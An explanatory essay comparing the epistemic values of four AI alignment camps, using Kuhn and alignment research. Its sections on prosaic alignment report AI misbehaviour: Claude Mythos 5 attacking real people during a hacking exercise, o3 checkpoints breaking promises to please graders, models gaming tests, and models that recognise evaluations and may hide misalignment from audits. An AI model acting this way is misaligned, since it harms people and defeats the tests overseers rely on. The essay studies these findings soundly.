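# The epistemic values of AI alignment's research camps, and where the differences come from

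## What epistemic values are and who the four camps are

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to keep them doing so as they grow more capable. Some researchers run experiments on today's models, some prove theorems about idealized agents, some study the internal workings of trained neural networks, and some study how governments and companies could limit the risks. People often sort these researchers into four camps and credit each with a favorite research virtue. A camp here is a loose group of researchers who share methods, venues and a sense of what good work looks like.

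An epistemic value is a quality that researchers treat as a reason to accept or pursue a piece of work, such as accuracy, scope or testability. Most researchers hold many of these values, so the interesting differences are in how much weight they give each one when values conflict.

Philosophers often define the term more narrowly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, epistemic or "cognitive" values are qualities such as predictive accuracy and explanatory power, which many philosophers regard as signs that a theory is true. The entry contrasts them with contextual values, which are moral, personal, social or political. The narrow definition would exclude at least one virtue that matters a great deal in alignment, the likelihood of finishing in time. This virtue doesn't make a project's conclusions more likely to be true, but it is a good reason to choose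 one project over another, and the wider definition includes it.

### Kuhn's five criteria

Much of this vocabulary goes back to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who named five characteristics of a good theory in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (a 1973 lecture, printed in 1977). An accurate theory has consequences that agree with existing experiments and observations. A consistent theory agrees with itself and with accepted theories about related parts of nature. A theory with broad scope has consequences that reach well past the facts it was built to explain. A simple theory brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected. A fruitful theory reveals new phenomena or previously unnoticed relationships among known ones. Kuhn considered the list incomplete but uncontroversial, and he argued that scientists can agree on all five characteristics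 and still choose different theories.

Sometimes this happens because they apply the same criterion differently. In the eighteenth-century dispute over combustion, the oxygen theory accounted for the weights that chemists measured in reactions. Supporters of the rival theory, which explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, had barely tried to account for them. But only the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. A chemist who cared only about accuracy still had to decide where accuracy mattered more. Astronomers had a similar problem with simplicity. Predicting a planet's position took about as much labor in Copernicus's sun-centered system as in Ptolemy's earth-centered one, so an astronomer calculating positions had no reason to call Copernicus's system simpler. But it was simpler for describing the broad pattern of the planets'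 motions, because it needed one circle per planet where Ptolemy's needed two.

Scientists can also give the criteria different weights. The physics of Copernicus's day explained falling stones and water pumps by assuming a stationary earth, so an astronomer who went by consistency alone had to side with Ptolemy. Anyone who sided with Copernicus gave more weight to something else, such as simplicity. Scientific American's *What It Means When Scientists Disagree* describes a later case. Nineteenth-century chemists could hardly make sense of reactions without atoms, and took that as a strong reason to believe in them. Physicists of the time were used to direct evidence and pointed out that no chemist had seen or measured an atom.

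In the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn attributed differences in how competent people weigh things partly to "individual personality and biography". According to the article *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality*, he later sorted the causes into three groups: a scientist's earlier experience in science, influences from outside science, and personality. He did not examine them further, but the article draws a mechanism from his remarks on teaching. Students learn what "simpler" or "more accurate" means from textbook cases, which textbook writers have simplified so that the winning theory looks plainly better. Real disputes are not that clear, so scientists have to adapt the textbook meaning to fit them, and have only their personal histories to guide them.

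Kuhn saw no fault in this. If two scientists disagree about the relative importance of fruitfulness and scope, he wrote in the same postscript, neither has made a mistake and neither is being unscientific. He also thought the variety useful. Most anomalies have ordinary explanations and most new theories are wrong, so science would stop if every scientist treated each anomaly as a crisis or took up each new theory. But there would be few or no revolutions if nobody ever did. Because individuals differ, some pursue an unlikely theory or a puzzling anomaly while the rest carry on with existing work, and the community spreads its risk without anyone planning it.

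The philosopher of science John Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, thinks the word "value" is misleading here. People choose their values with some freedom and prize them for their own sake, whereas a criterion like simplicity is useful only if it leads toward true theories. Whether it does depends on the world, not on what a community prefers. Norton complains that Kuhn never explains why his five criteria should lead toward the truth. The complaint has some force, and it also applies to alignment. A researcher who says "I just care more about generality" may be making a prediction about which kind of work will turn out to have helped, and unlike a taste, that prediction can be wrong.

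### Accepting a theory and pursuing a project

Kuhn's examples are about accepting or rejecting theories, such as when a chemist should give up phlogiston. Alignment researchers seldom face that choice, because their field has few theories developed enough to accept or reject. They mostly decide what to work on next.

Philosophers treat accepting a theory and pursuing an idea as separate decisions. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* traces the separation to Larry Laudan's 1977 work and extends it from theories to experiments. This suits alignment, where researchers often have to choose between experiments. According to *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025), to accept a theory is to hold that the evidence permits treating it as true. To pursue an idea is to judge that it deserves more work, which a person can do without believing it. An analogy or a rule of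 thumb is a poor ground for belief but may be good enough for deciding what to try. Two incompatible ideas can also both be worth a year's work, though they cannot both be true.

Two alignment researchers can therefore agree about every published result and still want to spend the next grant on different things. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues that this sort of disagreement is common in science and easy to misread. Drawing on cases from astronomy, geology and genetics, Lichtenstein finds that many apparent disputes over which theory is best are mainly about which will be best later, or which addresses the questions that matter most. Lichtenstein thinks Kuhn's list makes present and future merit harder to distinguish, because it puts fruitfulness, which is largely a promise about future research, beside criteria that a theory meets or fails today.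 Lichtenstein adds that rival programs are often "about the same thing" only at a coarse level of description, and that they emphasize different questions, data and methods. This fits alignment, where all four camps would say they are working on the risks of advanced AI but are answering different questions day to day.

The distinction also affects how to judge outside influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone accepts that scientists' own interests, their funders and society help determine which problems get studied. People disagree about whether these influences may also affect how scientists gather and weigh evidence. So it is not a problem in itself if an employer's priorities explain why someone works on one alignment project and not another. It would be more serious if those priorities affected how that person interpreted the results. In practice,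 choosing problems and weighing evidence are hard to separate. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who observes that research is iterative, and that after each result the researcher must decide again whether the line of work is worth continuing.

### The four camps

Researchers in prosaic empirical alignment assume that advanced AI will resemble today's trained neural networks, and they study alignment by experimenting on current models. In a typical project, they train a language model to misbehave in a known way, then check whether a given method can detect or remove the behavior. This camp is usually said to value testability on current models, meaning how much we can learn about a claim by experimenting on them.

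Researchers in agent foundations do mathematical and conceptual work on what agency, goals and optimization are, and they intend their results to hold for any capable agent, however it is built. They have a reputation for valuing generality and rigor. Generality is the range of systems, including future ones, that a result applies to. Rigor is how closely a conclusion follows from stated definitions and assumptions, with proof as the strictest form.

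Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behavior by finding the internal parts and computations that cause it. Its characteristic value is mechanistic understanding, or knowing what inside the network causes a behavior, beyond being able to predict or change it.

Governance-focused work is research on the rules, institutions and technical tools that governments and companies can use to limit risks from AI. People in this camp work under time constraints, so they value near-term tractability, or how likely an effort is to produce a usable result before it is needed.

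The camps overlap. Someone who finds the internal cause of a current model's false answers, and tests the finding by experiment, could belong to either of two camps. Everyone in the field also holds more than one of these values. An agent-foundations researcher would welcome a good experiment, and an experimenter would welcome a theorem, if getting it took no extra work.

### Two proposals, two sets of weights

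Epistemic values can trade off against one another, so a choice between research projects can depend on how much weight each value gets. Suppose a funder has money for one of two proposals, an experiment on current models or a theorem about idealized agents, and asks two advisers which to back. Assume for now that the advisers agree on how each proposal scores out of ten on each value, and differ only in how they weight the values. Each adviser's weights add up to 1, and all the numbers are invented.

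| | Experiment (score) | Theorem (score) | Experimentalist's weight | Theorist's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testability on current models | 9 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Generality | 3 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mechanistic understanding | 4 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Near-term tractability | 7 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Each adviser multiplies every score by its weight and adds up the results. The experimentalist's total for the experiment is (0.5 × 9) + (0.2 × 3) + (0.1 × 4) + (0.2 × 7) = 6.9, and for the theorem it is 3.9. The theorist's totals are 4.2 for the experiment and 6.9 for the theorem. So the experimentalist recommends the experiment and the theorist recommends the theorem, even though they agree on every fact about both proposals.

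*Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* also expresses Kuhn's account of theory choice as a weighted sum, and points out that the ratio of two weights gives the rate at which someone would trade one value for the other. The experimentalist would give up as much as 2.5 points of generality for one more point of testability, while the theorist would want six points of testability to give up one point of generality. Because these rates are so far apart, sharing more facts about the two proposals is unlikely to lead the advisers to agree.

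Advisers can also differ in the scores they give. A third adviser has the same weights as the experimentalist but expects future AI systems to be very unlike current ones, and so thinks we can learn little about the claim that matters from an experiment on current models. This adviser scores the experiment 2 on testability, where the others gave it 9. The experiment's total drops to 3.4 while the theorem's stays at 3.9, so this adviser recommends the theorem. A funder who saw only the recommendations could not tell this adviser from the theorist, although the theorist differs from the experimentalist in values and the third adviser differs in beliefs. Anyone trying to explain why alignment researchers choose their projects has the same difficulty.

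A weighted sum is a crude model, especially for tractability. Duerr and Fischer describe choosing a project as comparing its expected gain with its cost, where the expected gain depends on how valuable the possible results are and how likely the project is to reach them. In that sense, likelihood multiplies the value of a result, but the table only adds it to the total. If the theorem's tractability were zero, meaning there was no chance of a proof in time, the theorist's total would fall only from 6.9 to 6.6, even though a result that never arrives should be worth nothing. Duerr and Fischer also doubt that such judgments usually reduce to a calculation. They expect competent people to rank and compare the virtues by reasoned judgment, and to check their trade-offs against other cases for consistency.

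The model, crude or not, illustrates Kuhn's point about risk. If every researcher shared the experimentalist's scores and weights and worked only on the top-ranked proposal, nobody would work on the theorem. If future systems then differed from current ones in some way that mattered, the field would have no other work to rely on. If everyone had the theorist's weights instead, nobody would run the experiment, which would be at least as bad if the next dangerous system were a slightly larger version of the current one. This is a reason to have some of each kind of researcher. It doesn't determine how many of each the field needs, and it gives no reason to think that the present mix, which nobody designed, is a good one.

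## Prosaic empirical alignment: testing on current models

### Christiano's 2016 argument

In November 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the word "prosaic" for AI that would match human behavior by scaling up known methods, without anyone having discovered much about how intelligence works. He expected the main method to be reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, or reward. Someone has to be able to calculate that score, which is harder to do for what people want than for profit.

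Christiano imagined an automated company that learns to maximize profit. Its shareholders benefit as long as they control its hardware and its reward, and the law can restrain it while it is weak. If such companies became too powerful for either shareholders or the law to control, nobody would have a ready way to make them serve human interests. Developers could agree to keep their systems limited, but each would gain by breaking the agreement.

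Christiano thought people should work on this problem before such AI existed, even without knowing the details of the eventual system. Suppose the right approach depends on some unknown technical detail, and the most likely possibility has probability *p*. A researcher who assumes that possibility is correct has a chance *p* of doing useful work, so knowing the answer in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*, or two if *p* is one half. He also argued from timing. If powerful AI comes soon, engineers will probably have built it with known methods, and few people will have worked on aligning it by then, so each hour of work will matter more.

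Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for agent foundations, believed that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that such claims are hard to establish because they have to rule out every possible solution. He added that if the problem is hopeless, strong evidence of that would be useful because it might persuade developers to coordinate on a different path.

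Christiano's argument supports an assumption about what advanced AI will be like, and little of it is about experiments. He said that the alignment proposals of 2016 were too vague to turn into code, and that researchers would need some good ideas before they knew which experiments to run. The camp's preference for experiments follows once his assumption about advanced AI looks sound and the systems exist. In 2016 Christiano claimed only that the chance of people building prosaic AI was above 10%. Ten years later, the leading models are large neural networks that companies train heavily by reinforcement learning, so anyone who expects their successors to be similar can test ideas on them now.

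### Why the camp trusts experiments

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) says that claiming progress in alignment requires being able to measure it. No one can test a model in every situation it might meet, so OpenAI relies on narrower tests and observations and treats how well these generalize as a central research question.

Part of the appeal is that developers can use the results immediately. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks signs of misbehavior from step to step and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a training run. It also gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures in other models. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. When a search exposes a gap in OpenAI's fixed tests, staff check the finding and write a new test. Developers would need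 several more steps to apply a theorem about idealized agents to any of this work.

Other people can also repeat an experiment. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's alignment team and AISI then published separate investigations. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 again attacked people, reasoning on invalid grounds that they were part of the simulation, and models from other companies gave similar results. These replications make it much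 harder to believe that the original incident was a fluke.

The reason that matters most for research is that experiments help correct errors. An author can remain sure of an argument when nobody has noticed a bad step in it, but can see when an experiment fails, as happened early in a 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

### An experiment on reward-seeking

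In reinforcement learning, a grader automatically scores a model's outputs, for instance by checking whether its code passes tests. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish them.

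Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the details. They hypothesized that reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking, because catering to the grader earns reward under almost any scoring rule. If so, a model's behavior should depend increasingly on its beliefs about the grader during training. They studied four checkpoints, or saved copies, from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

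In one transcript the researchers selected, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. To test whether beliefs about the grader drive behavior, the researchers had to change those beliefs. Writing "the grader prefers X" in the prompt would not be enough, because a capable model may disbelieve it or take it for a test. So they trained the models further on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals that presented an authority's preferences as fact. These preferences concerned trivial points of Python style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, or whether to build a list with a loop or a one-line "comprehension". The documents never showed an AI system complying, because a model could simply have imitated that.

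In the first version, each model learned the preference of one authority: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European law. The researchers tried this version on models trained to please a known authority, and the results did not distinguish between them. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and wrote comprehensions. The design looks reasonable on paper, and the researchers had to try it to find the flaw.

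In the revised design the authorities disagree. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers style *f* and a rival authority prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f*) − (rate of *f* when the rival prefers *f*).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers usually convert each rate *r* to its log-odds, ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)), before subtracting, because a rate of 98% can rise by only two percentage points however strong the effect is.

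Each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints for every pair that included the grader, but changed comparatively little for pairs without it, such as users against leadership. The growth was clear on short Python problems and mixed on more realistic programming exercises, and Højmark and colleagues do not know why.

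The next experiment was about honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Share of runs with a broken promise | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
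|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the log-odds scale, the gaps are about 0.7 and 4.2. The 87% is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before it saw any of the documents. It mostly stopped doing so once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, gave the same pattern.

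The hypothesis would have been weakened if the gap had stayed flat or shrunk during training. Equal growth in the pairs without the grader would also have counted against it, because later checkpoints might then have just been better at absorbing documents. But a flat result would have been easy to explain away. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they concede that finding no effect in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the setup is poor.

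Their checks on the method partly address this. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which authority each of three specially trained models was meant to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training rather than to the measure, which is plausible because the original model already leaned toward the grader. The best check used two models from another team, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, whose training had taught them to cheat on coding tests. In one, the average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 in the same model without that training. In the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

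These results are good evidence that reward-seeking grew during o3's training. They are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is the main cause in general, because the experiment covered one run of one model family and did not compare reinforcement learning with other possible causes. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the central part of the experiment because they would need OpenAI's unreleased checkpoints.

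### Will the results carry over to future models?

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, argues that most research plans ignore the moment when alignment is most likely to fail. He expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's capabilities suddenly start to generalize very widely but its alignment does not. Many properties that held until then would no longer hold. In a common analogy to human evolution, the sex drive served reproduction well until people became clever enough to invent contraception. Tests of the drive ten thousand years earlier would have consistently given reassuring results.

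Much everyday alignment work assumes that progress is generally smooth and that a model will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists these among the assumptions behind "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models by optimizing their outputs. It estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on this. The work loses much of its value if those assumptions are false, whether or not incentives also draw researchers toward easy problems, as some critics suspect.

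Christiano had already answered part of the objection in 2016. He argued that even people who are sure at least one qualitative change is coming can make some of their best progress by working with a concrete model they already have. His reason was that whatever comes next will probably use many of the same techniques and have the same problems with them.

Since then, some features that existed only in arguments have appeared in real systems. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely write the expected answers to tests into their code, train on test data and play down problems to score well. Where a dangerous feature is still missing, researchers can deliberately build it into a model and study the result. These models are imperfect copies of the real thing, though. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the small amount of training they used gave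 their models surface habits rather than deep preferences.

These replies answer the claim that current models have nothing relevant to study, but they do little to counter the sharp left turn argument. A trend across four checkpoints is a fair guide to a fifth if training continues in the same way, whereas Soares predicts that the trend will break. Neither experiments before the break nor years of smooth progress could rule it out. So the dispute is largely about a forecast and not about how much testability matters, as with the adviser who gave the experiment a low score on that measure.

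### Models that recognize tests

The other main objection concerns existing models. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Some could use this to underperform on tests of dangerous skills, or to appear safer than they are. In 96% of runs in AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. Ivanov reports in a forum post that Apollo Research gave test recognition as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

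This partly undercuts the first objection, because a model that can detect when it is being observed already has one of the features that were expected to make future systems dangerous and current ones poor stand-ins for them. Experiments on current models have therefore become more relevant, but their results are also harder to trust, since a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being observed.

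A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure that Anthropic applied to Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read the model's internal states, Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

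Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behavior in comparable real use. Contrary to expectation, all six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. Performance seems to have depended most on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones. Still, OpenAI reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for ranking models even though it overstated how often they would fail.

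Deliberate concealment would be worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a well-aligned model passes a test 95% of the time, and a badly aligned one that doesn't recognize the test passes 20% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is well aligned by 95/20, or nearly five. If the badly aligned model recognizes the test and hides its intentions, it might pass 90% of the time, and a pass would multiply the odds by only 95/90, or about 1.06. A failure would still double the odds that the model is badly aligned, but without concealment it would have multiplied them by 16. Redwood Research argues more generally that if models often know about an audit and can strategically hide misalignment, we should not expect the audit to catch them. It suggests measuring how good models are at hiding and using that to decide how far to trust a clean result.

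Good test results are already proving hard to interpret. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in follow-up work on the hacking incident. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Repeating the same test would not settle this, because the models would behave well in it under either explanation.

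Bad results are more reliable evidence than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count misbehavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. OpenAI's study is a reason for some caution, since a model can fail a test by misreading its purpose. But a model that behaves badly whenever it believes nothing is real will do harm each time that belief is mistaken. Mythos 5, for example, attacked real people after persuading itself that they were simulated.

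Researchers have several ways to make tests more trustworthy. They can observe real use, although serious failures may be too rare to show up. They can also rebuild tests from real conversations, but OpenAI warns that small inconsistencies in the simulated parts can reveal that the conversation is a test. Some try to steer a model's internal states so that it doesn't recognize tests. Højmark and colleagues train beliefs into the model so that the prompt contains nothing suspicious, but they are unsure this will keep working, because a more capable model might detect that its beliefs were altered.

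Whether experiments on current models can test a claim depends on the claim. Researchers can still learn a good deal about whether one training method produces more misbehavior than another, and a failure they can reproduce still needs an explanation. "This model is safe to release" has become much harder to test, because the main evidence for it is good behavior under observation. Tests can also become less useful over time, since one that looks realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. For people who give testability a lot of weight, checking whether tests still predict behavior in real use is as important as running them.

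## Agent foundations: generality and proof

Tests are hard to trust when models can recognize them. Researchers in agent foundations want conclusions that don't depend on observing a particular system. MIRI's technical research agenda calls for agents that reason well and "behave as intended even in situations never envisioned by the programmers". Researchers can't write tests for situations that no one has imagined, so this camp turns to mathematics.

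### Deconfusion

MIRI does this mathematics to reach the point where people can "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", which Soares calls deconfusion in MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018). MIRI doesn't expect engineers to learn what to build from most of it.

Soares's example is infinity. A ten-year-old may ask how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about this too. Georg Cantor and others later worked out coherent concepts, which students can now learn without being as good at mathematics as those mathematicians were.

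Soares thinks alignment needs the same kind of progress. A chess computer seems safe partly because it reasons about a board and not about the world, but it is hard to define reasoning about the world. Such reasoning can't require knowing the equations of physics, because ancient people managed without them. Until someone can define it, part of the alignment problem can't be stated precisely.

Trying to define an idea formally is a good way to find out whether it is clear. MIRI's logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It had no engineering use when MIRI published it, but MIRI values it as a clue to what people mean when they call a conjecture "probably" true.

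### What would stay unsolved if the problem were easier?

In a 2015 post for MIRI, Soares explained how the institute finds such confusions. Its researchers ask what they still could not solve if the challenge were far simpler. They keep a problem if they can do useful mathematics on it now, if ordinary AI research is unlikely to solve it, and if they could not safely leave it to a machine.

Suppose you have a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, and you want it to make as much diamond as possible. With that much computing power, many AI problems become easy in principle. If an indestructible box scored the computer's actions, the computer could treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box. It would throw out the programs that conflicted with its observations and favor the simpler ones among the rest. It could then take whatever actions those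 programs predicted would score highest, without ever needing to look inside them.

There is no such box for scoring the amount of diamond in the world. The computer would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and check how they are bonded. It would also have to keep the same goal after discovering that atoms are made of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares said that nobody knew how to write this program even with unlimited computing power, which suggested that some basic concepts were missing.

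Chess is the historical model for this approach. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no calculating machine could play it. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly if it had enough computing power, and a practical program first beat the world champion 46 years later. Soares thinks someone who knew only what Poe knew was not ready to write a practical chess program. But people built working steam engines before they had a science of heat, and they developed today's neural networks largely by trial and error. Soares grants that people can build powerful systems without theory, but claims they can't be confident such systems are safe.

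### Problems that must be solved in advance

Shimi's *Epistemic Cookbook for Alignment* compares alignment to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Scientists normally propose a model and check it against the world, while engineers try something, see how it fails and fix it. Neither method works in the usual way before the dangerous system exists, and there may be only one chance to get alignment right once it does.

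Shimi thinks experiments can still be useful, but that they need an extra argument connecting today's systems to future ones, and that researchers should also borrow methods from other fields. Theoretical computer scientists, for example, are especially good at learning from problems they can't solve. They can show that a problem is hard by showing that an easier version is already hard, just as someone who can't run five kilometers can't run a marathon.

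Soares's question relies on this reasoning, so it works only if the simplified problem is easier. In one respect the diamond problem may be harder than the real one. A language model learns a usable concept of diamond from human writing, without anyone specifying where the carbon atoms are in its model of the world. An unsolved simplified problem therefore need not be an obstacle in practice, though this doesn't show that a powerful system would reliably pursue diamond. Shimi's argument has also lost some force as more of the feared behavior has appeared in systems that people can study.

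In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Vanessa Kosoy (2023) calls for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents and argues that data can't replace it. Without a theory, it is hard to know whether results will extend to larger systems, different designs or new situations. This argument would apply even if the dangerous system already existed. Kosoy's model is cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure doesn't help someone who uses their birthday as a password, but it shows which assumptions people have to check. Kosoy prefers that to a long informal argument in which any step could hide an assumption.

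### A theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, but their paper *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves the kind of result this camp wants. They ask whether an agent could become good at many long tasks without learning how its surroundings work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested in 1991 that something like this was possible, arguing that the world is its own best model.

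The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. For each state and action, fixed probabilities determine which state comes next. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

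The agent is a deterministic rule that picks an action based on a goal and the history so far. It has failure rate δ up to depth *n* if, for every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, its chance of success is at least 90% of the best possible chance. A world model here is a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities, with a limit on the error.

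The theorem is that anyone who can query such an agent can work out a world model from its choices. If *p* is the true probability of some transition and *n* is greater than 1, the estimate satisfies

|estimate − *p*| ≤ √[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot gets through a sticky door on 70% of its pushes, but we don't know that number. We give it a goal with two options: push the door ten times and get through at most *r* times, or push it ten times and get through more than *r* times. Each option requires a different first move, so the robot reveals its choice immediately. These are the chances for a few values of *r*:

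| *r* | At most *r* successes | More than *r* successes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than *r* |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than *r* |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most *r* |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most *r* |

An optimal robot switches at *r* = 7, so we estimate the probability as 7/10. A robot with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point, because choosing a 35% chance over a 65% chance would break its guarantee. With δ = 0.5 it could choose wrongly at 6 or 7, but not at 5 or 8, so the estimate would fall between 0.6 and 0.8. More pushes give a finer estimate, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

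For the door, an agent with δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101 gives an estimate within about 0.07 of the truth. Even with δ = 0.9, an agent with *n* = 10,001 gives an estimate within about 0.02. So an agent that is poor at very long tasks, but still reliably better than hopeless, must have accurate information about its environment. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only cares about the next step need not have this information. Its choices can be optimal without revealing anything useful about the probabilities.

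### What follows for a real network

The theorem applies to any agent that meets its conditions, whatever its design or training. But nobody can calculate the best possible success rate for most real tasks, so nobody can establish δ for a language model working as an agent. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover. They trained these agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the exact conditions matter less than the proof implies, at least in a very small environment.

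Language models also usually choose their words partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, but with a looser bound and only for δ below one half. The limit on δ is needed because an agent that flips a coin between two options always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing.

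Oddly, the extension implies that an agent's choices must reveal the transition probabilities even if every state looks identical to it, because the goals refer to the true states rather than the agent's observations. After the first move, the agent can do as well as possible by acting at random until it succeeds, and it may never know that it has. Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold if delay made the agent worse off, as it does for any real agent.

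The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its information to plan. A giant table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet its conditions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" for many different things, including video generators and learned simulators, so readers could easily read too much into the title of Richens and colleagues' paper. A network that meets the conditions must contain the information somewhere, because the network determines the agent's choices, but the theorem doesn't show where the information is or what form it takes.

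The limits on rare events matter more for safety. If a transition has a probability of one in a thousand, the error bound for δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability, so a very capable agent could be badly wrong about a rare disaster. The theorem is about knowledge, so it applies equally to an agent that wants to help people and one that wants to harm them.

### Generality without rigor, and rigor without generality

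Agent foundations is known for both generality and rigor, but a result can have either without the other. Cifuentes illustrates the definitions with an agent on a line of five positions that must reach either end and then step back to the middle. Given the chance that each kind of move succeeds, it is easy to prove rigorously whether always moving left or always moving right is better, but the proof applies to almost nothing else.

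The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that, for most goals, an intelligent agent would find it useful to survive and acquire resources, an idea he calls "instrumental convergence." His argument covers a huge range of agents but rests on informal reasoning. Alex Turner and colleagues later proved narrower versions of it for particular mathematical environments. As Shimi explains, they showed that such behavior is optimal for most variants of a goal when the environment has certain symmetries.

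Proof also doesn't guarantee that a result means what its name suggests. A well-known 1970 theorem supposedly shows that any good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in the proof could be a rule that takes the same action in every state. Almost nobody would call such a rule a model, but checking the proof more carefully would not expose the problem, because the mathematics can still be correct.

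### Feedback, idealization and time

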